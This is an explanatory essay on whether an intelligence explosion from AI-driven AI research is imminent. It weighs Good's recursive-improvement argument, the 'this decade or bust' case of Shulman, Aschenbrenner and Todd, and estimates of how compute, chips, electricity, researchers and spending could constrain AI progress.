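# Is an intelligence explosion imminent, or does it recede if AI progress stalls?

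## What an intelligence explosion is and what drives AI progress

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI that improves AI makes capabilities grow faster and faster, far beyond the pace of earlier years. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a remote possibility. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, and those companies aim to automate AI research itself. On one view, the next few years will determine whether an explosion happens, because the money, chips and people moving into AI cannot keep growing at the present rate. Judging that view requires some agreement on what would count as an explosion and where AI progress comes from.

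### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more probable than not that the first such machine would appear within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks old AI predictions, lists that forecast as a failure, but Good's argument doesn't depend on the date because it concerns only what happens once such a machine exists.

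Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not happen if improvements become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something other than intelligence. For example, if each generation of machines takes a year to design the next, and each improvement is half as large as the one before, the improvements add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Progress then peters out even though every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed. If each improvement is larger than the last, the sum has no limit and the pace keeps rising.

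Good's argument therefore needs a further premise about how much extra design ability each gain in intelligence brings. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, the proportionality thesis, under which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in a survey of six decades of terminology. Whether anything like it holds for AI research is an empirical question.

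### Four outcomes that look alike at first

AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion. The table shows four possible courses with invented figures, where 1 is the amount of progress that used to take a year.

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady faster progress | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceleration that fades | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
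| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

A one-time speed-up comes from a gain that can't be repeated. For example, if the low-level code that runs on AI chips achieves half the efficiency the hardware allows, even a perfect AI programmer can only double it, and afterwards progress returns to its old pace.

In steady faster progress, the pace rises once and then holds. Something like this may already have happened. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its report *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method can raise the pace in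 this way without AI speeding up AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that fades a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of building a model than at others. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute (computing power), and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process needs reduces the total from 100 to 75. Two more halvings reduce it to 62.5 and then to about 56, but further improvements to the same process can't bring it below 50. Progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

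Self-sustaining acceleration means that feedback alone keeps the pace of progress rising, without faster growth in outside resources. Cunningham and colleagues test for this strictly, by holding human labour, training compute and every other outside input fixed and asking whether the growth rate still rises as the technology improves. If a company doubles its spending every few months, its progress may well accelerate, but the spending could be the whole reason. They define an intelligence explosion even more strictly, requiring capabilities to reach infinity in finite time. The looser definition, a period of ever faster progress that may end at some physical limit, is more useful in practice.

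In the table, fading and self-sustaining acceleration are identical for the first three years. An observer who sees the pace more than double by the end of year three knows that progress is accelerating but very little about how long that will last. Learning more requires looking at what is causing the acceleration.

AI progress could also accelerate on tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of programming and mathematics, while the abilities that matter most to the wider economy improve at an ordinary rate. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they allow that a narrow system might discover methods that also work on other tasks.

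### Compute, efficiency and researchers

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training a model takes a large amount at once. Running the finished model, called inference, takes some for every answer. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which they use to test ideas before committing to a large training run. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and that experiments used the rest.

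The other main source of progress is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves with better model designs, training procedures and data. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match its basic performance by a factor of 700, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

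Effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, or the amount of computing power that would have given the same result with the old methods. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that training compute in notable frontier models grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of about 3. At those rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 in one year and about 180 in two. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in two years.

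That calculation is more precise than the evidence supports. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they take the growth in capability, subtract what extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. Anyone who overestimates the compute behind recent models will therefore underestimate the efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025 in its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The estimates cover different periods and count different things. The threefold figure covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while the MIRI range also includes later training.

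That later training has become very important. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, which reflects how well the underlying model compresses text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can produce gains like this from much the same base model.

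A second doubt about the multiplication is that some improvements pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and others, describe an extreme case in which the available training compute caps the gains from better algorithms. If compute stops growing in that case, capability eventually stops rising however good the research is. They also offer a more hopeful reading, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found others if they had not. The two readings imply quite different outcomes if compute growth slows.

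The third input is researchers. Training a human researcher takes many years, while a company can run another copy of an AI model as soon as it has the chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together those trends would let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year. Once the copies can do useful research, the feedback loop that Good described begins, in which better algorithms give more and better AI researchers, who look for better algorithms.

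### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

How much the extra AI labour helps depends on what research involves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing code and assembling data. They run the experiments, sometimes across thousands of chips that need monitoring. Then they analyse the results and decide what to try next. AI has advanced furthest in writing code. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI monitors large training runs.

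Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 5 days, but the other work still takes 50. The project now takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the other work would still take 50 days, so the project could never be more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe an example in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). As AI-written code multiplied at the company, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

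The speedup shrinks further beyond the research team. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast but that AI progress as a whole is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the relevant labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. More recent measurements at Anthropic suggest a considerably larger overall effect, but there is still reason to expect AI progress to speed up less than engineering does.

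The 100-day example assumes a fixed mix of work. When coding takes less effort, people do more of it, and Anthropic reports that its staff now build exploratory tools and fix old problems that nobody would otherwise have worked on. The limit also changes whenever AI takes over another activity. Much therefore depends on whether AI can learn to choose good questions and abandon bad ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Favaro and Clark agree that the large remaining gaps are in judgment, but they argue that most AI progress is incremental and needs little inspiration, and that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires.

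### "Recursive self-improvement" and "imminent"

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in much of the public argument and causes much of the confusion. Everyone who uses it has in mind some feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. But two researchers at the testing organisation METR observe that some people apply it to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that develops its successor without human help. Engineers have added other meanings. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reserves the term for systems that also get better at judging what counts as an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found related terms applied to everything from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

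Autonomy and acceleration are separate. An AI system could run a laboratory with no people in it and make slower progress than the people did. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Cunningham, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely manage alone. Human researchers with AI assistants could also accelerate for years while still making every important decision themselves. Someone who hears "recursive self-improvement has begun" may think it means either situation, or merely that programmers use AI. It is safest to use the term in its broadest sense, for any feedback, weak or strong, because the strength of the feedback then remains a question to answer with evidence.

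A METR study of Anthropic in November 2026 found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and commentators drew different conclusions from it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this was good evidence of "weak recursion", in which a technology helps to produce better versions of itself, as iron tools once helped to make more iron. He saw almost no evidence of "strong recursion", in which AI plans and carries out the development of its successor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the same doubling as a sign that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) might be less than a year away. Both accept that AI is speeding up the work, but Ball was describing how people and AI divide it now, while Mowshowitz was extending a trend, so evidence for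 one claim does not settle the other.

An intelligence explosion is "imminent" here if self-sustaining acceleration starts within about five years of December 2026, or by about the end of 2031. Anthropic used the word for a lower threshold in its filing for a stock market listing, which Hyperdimensional quotes. The company disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company could meet that definition and then progress at a faster but steady pace, or its acceleration could fade.

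## The argument: an explosion soon, or a lower chance each year afterwards

Several writers on AI have argued that an intelligence explosion will either begin fairly soon or become less likely in each later year. The argument is conditional. It gives no reason by itself to expect an explosion, and people who put the overall probability at 10% can accept it as readily as people who put it at 90%. It concerns timing, or how much of that probability belongs to the next few years. It has five steps:

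1. Gains in AI capability follow growth in compute and research effort.
2. Much of that growth comes from redirecting money, chips, electricity and people from other uses, and redirection has a ceiling.
3. The ceiling will start to slow growth between about 2028 and 2032.
4. AI that can do AI research could replace the missing growth.
5. Therefore either such AI arrives before growth slows, in which case an explosion may follow, or the annual chance of its arrival falls.

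The annual chance is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The event can still happen after its annual chance falls. If the chance is 10% this year and 2% in every later year, the total probability that it has happened keeps rising, but much more slowly.

### Why growth matters more than size

The argument starts from the claim that AI progress depends on proportional growth in training compute. Benjamin Todd describes this pattern in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Performance on many tests rose steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute, so going from 1 unit of compute to 10 yields roughly as much progress as going from 10 to 100. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run this year and the same amount on the same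 chips next year therefore gains nothing from scale.

Redirecting existing resources to AI can produce very fast growth for a while. Suppose AI takes 5% of the output of the most advanced chip factories and its share doubles every year. After four years the share is 80%, and in the fifth year it can grow by a quarter at most. From then on, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as companies build factories and improve the chips. Similarly, AI companies can recruit physicists and programmers from other fields only until most of those willing and able to move have done so. Todd thinks present trends can continue until at least 2028, and he calls the period from about 2028 to 2032 the "moment of truth".

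AIs that can do research could be copied, which could remove the limit on people. They could not produce chips as quickly, but they could use existing chips better. Step 4 therefore requires AI to contribute enough to make up for what the human workforce and the chip supply no longer add. Even then, an explosion requires feedback strong enough to sustain itself, which is why step 5 uses the word "may".

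### From Shulman to Todd

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said AI progress might stall if companies went as far as $100 billion training runs and recruited most of the available talent from neighbouring fields, but software progress still fell short. They would then have to wait for ordinary economic and population growth to supply more money and talent. He called the rapid redirection of resources "a one-time thing", so he thought advanced AI was relatively likely to arrive in the next ten years, compared with the rest of the century.

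Later in the interview, Shulman supported this with the history of compute. Since the early 1950s, the compute used for the largest machine-learning systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A little over half of those orders of magnitude came by 2010, and the rest came in only about 13 years. If nobody knows how much compute advanced AI requires, a period that covers many orders of magnitude is more likely to reach that amount than one that covers few.

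Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, though he had once been sceptical of forecasts that singled out the present decade because they seemed to rest on the common mistake of thinking one's own time special. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), he writes that he changed his mind when he saw that the uncertainty should be over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires, rather than how many years it will take. He defines AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade, whereas Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, brought only 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

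In a passage headed "It's this decade or bust", Aschenbrenner added detail on why the growth can't last. Spending on the largest computing clusters might reach $100 billion or even $1 trillion, after which it could rise little faster than the economy, at perhaps 2% a year. Chips have improved unusually fast because designers have specialised them for AI and made them calculate with less precise numbers, which can be done only once. Algorithmic progress should also slow once most of the talented people who might work on AI are already doing so.

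Patel used the phrase himself in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) but immediately corrected it to a lower probability per year, which he admitted was less catchy. He also expected the inability to learn on the job to hold back current AI systems for years, and he gave even odds that AI would learn as well as a human employee by 2032. Since 2032 is outside "this decade", his forecast illustrates why the conclusion is about a fall in the annual chance, not a deadline.

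Todd's version is the most cautious about how sudden the change would be. He writes for 80,000 Hours that if AI capable of contributing to AI research has not arrived by 2028 to 2032, the annual probability "decreases substantially", but progress slows gradually rather than halting. His March 2025 article described two futures, one in which transformative AI arrived by around 2030 and one in which progress slowed. The October 2026 update adds a third, in which growth starts to slow and automated coders still arrive in the early 2030s. The 2028 to 2032 window stayed the same, even though AI improved faster than Todd had expected.

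The three writers are timing slightly different events. Aschenbrenner's threshold is AI that can do a researcher's whole job. Shulman told Patel that an explosion has to start with something weaker, because AI equal to people in every respect would already be "deep, deep into" one. He looked for the point at which AI contributes about as much to progress as people do, raising their effective productivity by 50% to 100%. Todd's phrase, "capable of contributing to AI research", is weaker still if read literally, and AI already meets it, since models write much of the code at the leading companies. The argument works only if the phrase means a contribution large enough to offset slower growth in people and chips. An easier threshold would be reached sooner, but reaching it would be weaker evidence that an explosion will follow.

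### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how slower growth lowers the annual chance of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the effective compute needed for AI that can take over AI research is equally likely to fall in each of the next ten orders of magnitude. Suppose also that effective compute grows 12-fold a year for the next four years. Todd estimates that it has recently grown at this rate, with training compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. After the four years, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by only 50% a year, so effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5).

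Twelvefold growth covers about 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, so the chance in the first year is 1.08 out of 10, or about 11%. If developers have not reached the threshold after three years, they have ruled out 3.24 orders and 6.76 remain, so the chance in year four is 1.08 ÷ 6.76, or about 16%. In year five, growth covers 0.35 of the remaining 5.68 orders, and the annual chance falls to about 6%.

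If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next thirty orders of magnitude, rather than ten, the chance of success is much lower in both years, at about 4% in year four and 1.4% in year five. But it falls by a similar factor between the two years, 2.9 with thirty orders and 2.6 with ten, because the drop comes almost entirely from the change in growth. People who disagree about how hard it is to automate AI research can therefore agree that the annual chance will fall.

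They might still disagree about how much growth will slow. The table compares the chance of an explosion in year five under three assumptions about later growth, after the same four years of 12-fold growth.

| Growth from year five | Chance in year five, ten orders | Chance in year five, thirty orders |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year (no slowdown) | 19% | 4.2% |
| 4.5-fold (compute slows, efficiency gains continue) | 11% | 2.5% |
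| 2.25-fold (both slow) | 6% | 1.4% |

If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the annual chance falls by less than a third from year four in the ten-order case. The size of the fall depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Aschenbrenner calls this the hardest part to predict. Todd gives two reasons to expect a slowdown: each discovery is harder than the last and so needs more researchers, and researchers need compute for experiments.

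If the slowdown is gradual, the annual chance also falls gradually instead of dropping suddenly. If effective compute grows 8-fold in year five, then 5-fold, 3.5-fold and 2.25-fold over the next three years, the annual chance in the ten-order case goes from 16% to 15%, 13% and 10%.

The slogan "this decade or bust" also leaves out a possible later rise in the annual chance. In the example with ten orders of magnitude and a sharp slowdown, the chance rises again after year five and returns to 16% in about year fifteen, because the threshold has to lie somewhere in the range and less and less of the range remains. A forecaster who doubts the upper limit would expect a weaker recovery or none. The claim that the chance will be lower in every later year therefore depends on how far away the threshold might be, as well as on slower growth.

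Situational Awareness distinguishes the single most likely year from the median, the year by which the total probability reaches 50%. The example also shows how far apart the two can be. In the thirty-order case, each of the first four years has a probability of 3.6% as seen from the start, and each later year has only 1.2%. The first four years are therefore the most likely, yet the median is about 34 years away. In the ten-order case, the median is about six years away. The claim that an explosion will probably happen this decade needs much more evidence than the claim that this decade is the most likely time for one, though the two are easy to confuse.

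### Whether ideas follow resources

The example assumes that the chance of success depends on how fast resources grow. Someone might object that AI still lacks a few important ideas, and that finding them doesn't depend on spending. If a missing idea is equally likely to turn up in any year, slower growth doesn't lower the chance of finding it.

A related objection is that ideas do depend on resources, but on the amount rather than its growth. Suppose 100,000 researchers each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding the missing idea. The annual chance that someone finds it is then nearly 10%, and it stays there as long as they keep working, even if nobody joins them. On this view, the years after the scale-up could be the most likely yet to produce the idea, because the field would have more people and more chips than ever before.

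In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability of success, and lowered his estimate of that probability with every failure. His result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the three definitions he tried. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 15% when it was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest system so far, and 8% when it was a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put in.

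Davidson made those estimates in 2021 and deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be, so they are of little use as forecasts today, but the definitions are still useful for testing the argument. If trials are counted in calendar years, slower growth doesn't change the number of trials per year. If they are defined by compute, a year contains about 140 trials when the largest training run grows fourfold and about 40 when it grows by half. Davidson gave each definition a weight of one third. For a reader who is similarly unsure, the annual chance would fall by less than the worked example suggests.

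Proponents reply that researchers find the easy ideas first. Todd argues that a constant rate of progress ultimately requires an exponentially growing workforce. If so, the annual chance for the 100,000 researchers falls over time, as it does under Davidson's third definition. Suppose they have already done a million years of work in total. This year they add 10% to that total, or about ten trials. After another decade, the same annual effort adds only 5%, or about five trials, so the annual chance falls gradually over the decade.

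This reply works better for the many small improvements that make up most AI research than for a single missing insight. Patel's example of a missing insight is how to make AI learn on the job. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models, although he thought it plausible that researchers would find one within seven years. In a response to his post on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies would probably automate AI research before AI could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. A model that needs far more practice than a person can still become good at the job if its developers can supply that practice. The missing insight would then matter less to the argument than it seems to.

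In a broader reply for 80,000 Hours, Todd says that as one source of progress has begun to run out, researchers have looked for another, and have found a new one every year or two. For example, reasoning models took off in 2024, just as many people were saying that larger training runs no longer brought much improvement. Todd expects this pattern to continue as long as compute and talent keep growing. His reply therefore supports the argument, because fewer new methods should appear when that growth slows.

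In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't place AGI far in the future, because much depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He lists some of the landmarks so far: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind today's language models in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and extended reasoning in 2024. After 1967, the gaps between landmarks shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two, as one would expect if new ideas came faster as resources grew. This is weak evidence, though, because some recent advances may seem less important in twenty years, and a list compiled in 2050 might leave them out.

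### Whether the threshold is within reach

The scale-up might also end long before AI can take over AI research. In the thirty-order example, four years of 12-fold growth have only a 14% chance of reaching the threshold. Saying that such years "decide" the matter would be misleading, because they would very probably pass without an explosion. The annual chance of an explosion, already low, would then fall further.

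Shulman replies to Patel that the range of possible compute requirements has limits. AI was never likely to emerge from less compute than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute. It should also take less compute than evolution used to produce human intelligence, because developers have far more efficient methods than random mutation. In the 2000s he would have given similar weight to requirements of 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. By 2023 he thought the scale-up would cover about half the remaining orders of magnitude below the evolutionary limit. That would justify putting about half of one's probability on AI arriving during the scale-up, assuming people build such AI at all.

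The limits are more persuasive than the substantial assumption that the threshold is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between them. If each *amount* of compute between the limits were equally likely instead, 90% of the probability would fall in the last order of magnitude, and the present scale-up would hardly matter. Orders of magnitude are the more sensible unit because each tenfold increase in compute brings steady gains, but those gains don't show that the threshold is equally likely to be near or far.

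AI's current abilities are better evidence on that point. Todd notes that AI is strongest in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, which have much in common with AI research. This suggests that the threshold is near, although he takes seriously the possibility that AI will remain poor at long, ill-defined work that is hard to check.

Failure to reach the threshold would also be evidence about how far away it is. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in the ten-order and thirty-order ranges, and the threshold doesn't appear in four years of 12-fold growth. They should now put about 60% on the wider range, because failure was more likely if the threshold could be far away. Their annual chance falls from about 9% in year four to 3% in year five, almost entirely because growth has slowed. Learning that the threshold is probably farther away matters more later. If it still hasn't appeared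 by year fifteen, their annual chance is about 5%, compared with 16% for someone who was sure of the ten-order range.

### Outcomes between an explosion and a slowdown

AI could also make research moderately faster without starting an explosion, a possibility missing from the two branches of the argument's conclusion. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario in which AI helps people look for conceptual breakthroughs but only doubles their speed and makes none of the breakthroughs itself. In that scenario, training new models also becomes more complex, and budgets stop growing exponentially.

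In the worked example, an uplift of that kind would replace part of the lost growth. Suppose that after year four, researchers without AI would improve efficiency by 50% a year, and AI lets them do two years' work in one. Efficiency then grows 2.25-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, and effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.25, or about 3.4. In the ten-order case, the chance in year five is about 9%, compared with 6% without AI's help and 16% in year four. The chance still falls, as the argument predicts, but progress continues and may reach the threshold some years later.

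Proponents can accept this. Todd's middle scenario allows for an automated coder in the early 2030s, followed by either a rapid acceleration or a slower one lasting three to ten years. The argument then supports the claim that the less AI contributes by the time the ceiling slows growth, the more the annual chance of an explosion falls.

AI could also raise the ceiling without doing any AI research. If it earns enough money in the rest of the economy, companies can pay for factories and power plants that would otherwise be too expensive. In an extreme example Shulman gave Patel, a chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars might run AI doing work worth close to $10 million a year. Buyers could then afford to pay ten times as much to have chip factories built sooner. Todd likewise thinks that trillions of dollars in revenue might overcome some of the limits on chips and electricity. The dates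 in step 3 therefore depend partly on how useful AI becomes in ordinary work. Strong demand could extend the scale-up past 2032 even if AI systems doing research still needed humans for every important decision.

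## How much of AI's growth comes from redirected money, chips, power and people

The argument assumes that much of the growth in AI's inputs comes from redirecting a rising share of what the world already produces, and that this share will soon stop rising. The table gives rough estimates for each input in late 2026.

| Input | Recent growth | How far AI's share could still rise | Growth once the share is steady |
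|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | 2.6- to 3-fold a year | About 2-fold | 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year |
| Electricity for AI | Roughly follows chip numbers | About 10-fold, to 40% of US supply | About 3% a year |
| Researchers | 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year | Unknown | Limited by how fast new people train |
| Money | 2-fold a year for AI chips, 3- to 4-fold for compute at leading AI companies | Depends on revenue | About as fast as the economy |

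### Chips

The compute available for training and running AI has grown about threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. By Todd's figures, spending on AI chips roughly doubles each year, and each dollar buys about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. The largest training runs have grown fourfold a year because companies have also devoted a rising share of their compute to them. Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page gives the latest annual increase in compute capacity as 2.6-fold, though one year is weak evidence and this figure may not measure quite the same thing as the threefold one.

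Much of the growth came from factories that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, chipmakers produced close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to new designs. Taiwan's TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips. In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that AI used less than 10% of TSMC's advanced output. By October 2026, Todd put the share at around half.

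If both are right, the share rose at least fivefold in about 28 months. Compute growing threefold a year would rise about 13-fold in that time, so the rising share accounts for more than 60% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Everything else, including better chips and new factories, contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 1.5 a year. The calculation is crude because the two writers may not count the same factories as advanced, but it supports the premise that most of the growth in chips came from redirection.

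A share of one half can double only once more. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, does not expect even that. He said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that the phone and PC industries had no more capacity to give up. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

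After that, the supply of chips can grow only as fast as companies equip new factories. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Todd writes that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. He cites Dylan Patel's interview and a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines.

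Dylan Patel gave numbers of EUV machines, from which the percentage can be calculated. He said that chipmakers had 250 to 300 of them and that ASML could make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade. The table starts from 275 machines and fills in the years he skipped. It also shows what would happen if ASML raised its output by 30% a year from 2027.

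| Year | New machines (Dylan Patel) | Growth in machines in use | New machines (30% a year) | Growth in machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 25% | 70 | 25% |
| 2027 | 80 | 23% | 91 | 26% |
| 2028 | 90 | 21% | 118 | 27% |
| 2029 | 100 | 19% | 154 | 28% |
| 2030 | 100 | 16% | 200 | 28% |

On his numbers, growth in 2029 is 19%, very close to Todd's 20%. But ASML has since become more ambitious, saying in July 2026 that it intended to expand EUV capacity by nearly a third a year, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company plans to shorten its testing, move production into clean-room space now used for research, and help suppliers remove their own bottlenecks. ASML has also found a way to strengthen the light source, which it hopes will raise output per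 machine by half in less than a decade, according to Wccftech's *ASML set to boost chip output by ramping EUV power*. That would add 4% or 5% a year.

Todd assumes that better chips add another 30% a year. With 20% more chips, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.56 a year, which he rounds to 50% growth. With 28% more machines the factor is about 1.66, and with the stronger light source it is a little over 1.7. ASML's new plan therefore raises growth, but leaves it far below the recent threefold rate.

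For these figures to hold, ASML's customers would have to expand as quickly. A Broadcom executive has called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips. Doubling in ten years means growing only about 7% a year. In IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*, ASML's chief executive says the whole chip industry grew at about that rate before AI pushed its growth above 20%.

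### Electricity

AI's share of electricity is much smaller than its share of advanced chips. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at their current level. He also lists other estimates, which range from 3.5% to 8.4%. The highest comes from the research organisation RAND, which expects AI to need 117 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2028. A further tenfold increase from Todd's 4% would bring AI to 40% of US supply.

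The pace of building power stations may limit AI's growth sooner than those shares suggest. RAND projects that the United States will add almost 160 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2028. That is about 40 GW a year, or about 3% of the 1,230 GW total that Todd gives. Dylan Patel expected new US data centres to need about 20 GW in 2026, which is about half of a year's new capacity. If the pace of data centre construction doubled again, they would use all of it, unless power companies built faster or other customers used less.

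Power companies can probably build faster. Dylan Patel thinks electricity will not hold back AI in the United States and that chips will again become the limit. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has finished one in eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. Todd is less confident, because new power stations take time to build and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them.

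### Researchers

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, or roughly 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period. Those totals include people who sell products or run offices, so they are a weak guide to the number of researchers. Todd uses the number of machine-learning papers, which has doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year), as another rough guide to the research workforce, though most papers do nothing to advance the leading models.

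Nobody has a good estimate of how many people could do the work, so the ceiling on the workforce is unknown. If it is ten times the current workforce, doubling every two years would use up the supply in under seven years. If it is a hundred times, the same growth could last 13 years. Todd thinks growth can easily continue to the end of the decade and will probably slow in the early 2030s. The evidence for a ceiling on people by 2032 is therefore much weaker than the evidence for one on chips.

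### Revenue and borrowing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $600 billion of capital spending in 2026. Dylan Patel put the total at about $1 trillion, including the rest of the supply chain. A Brookings Institution paper projects $10 trillion of spending on data centres, power, chips and computer equipment between 2025 and 2032, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. That is 3.6% of US national income each year, a larger share than electrification, the highways or the internet ever took.

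The projected $10 trillion over eight years averages $1.25 trillion a year. If the two totals count similar spending, the industry had nearly reached that average by 2026, so the projection leaves little room for spending to keep doubling.

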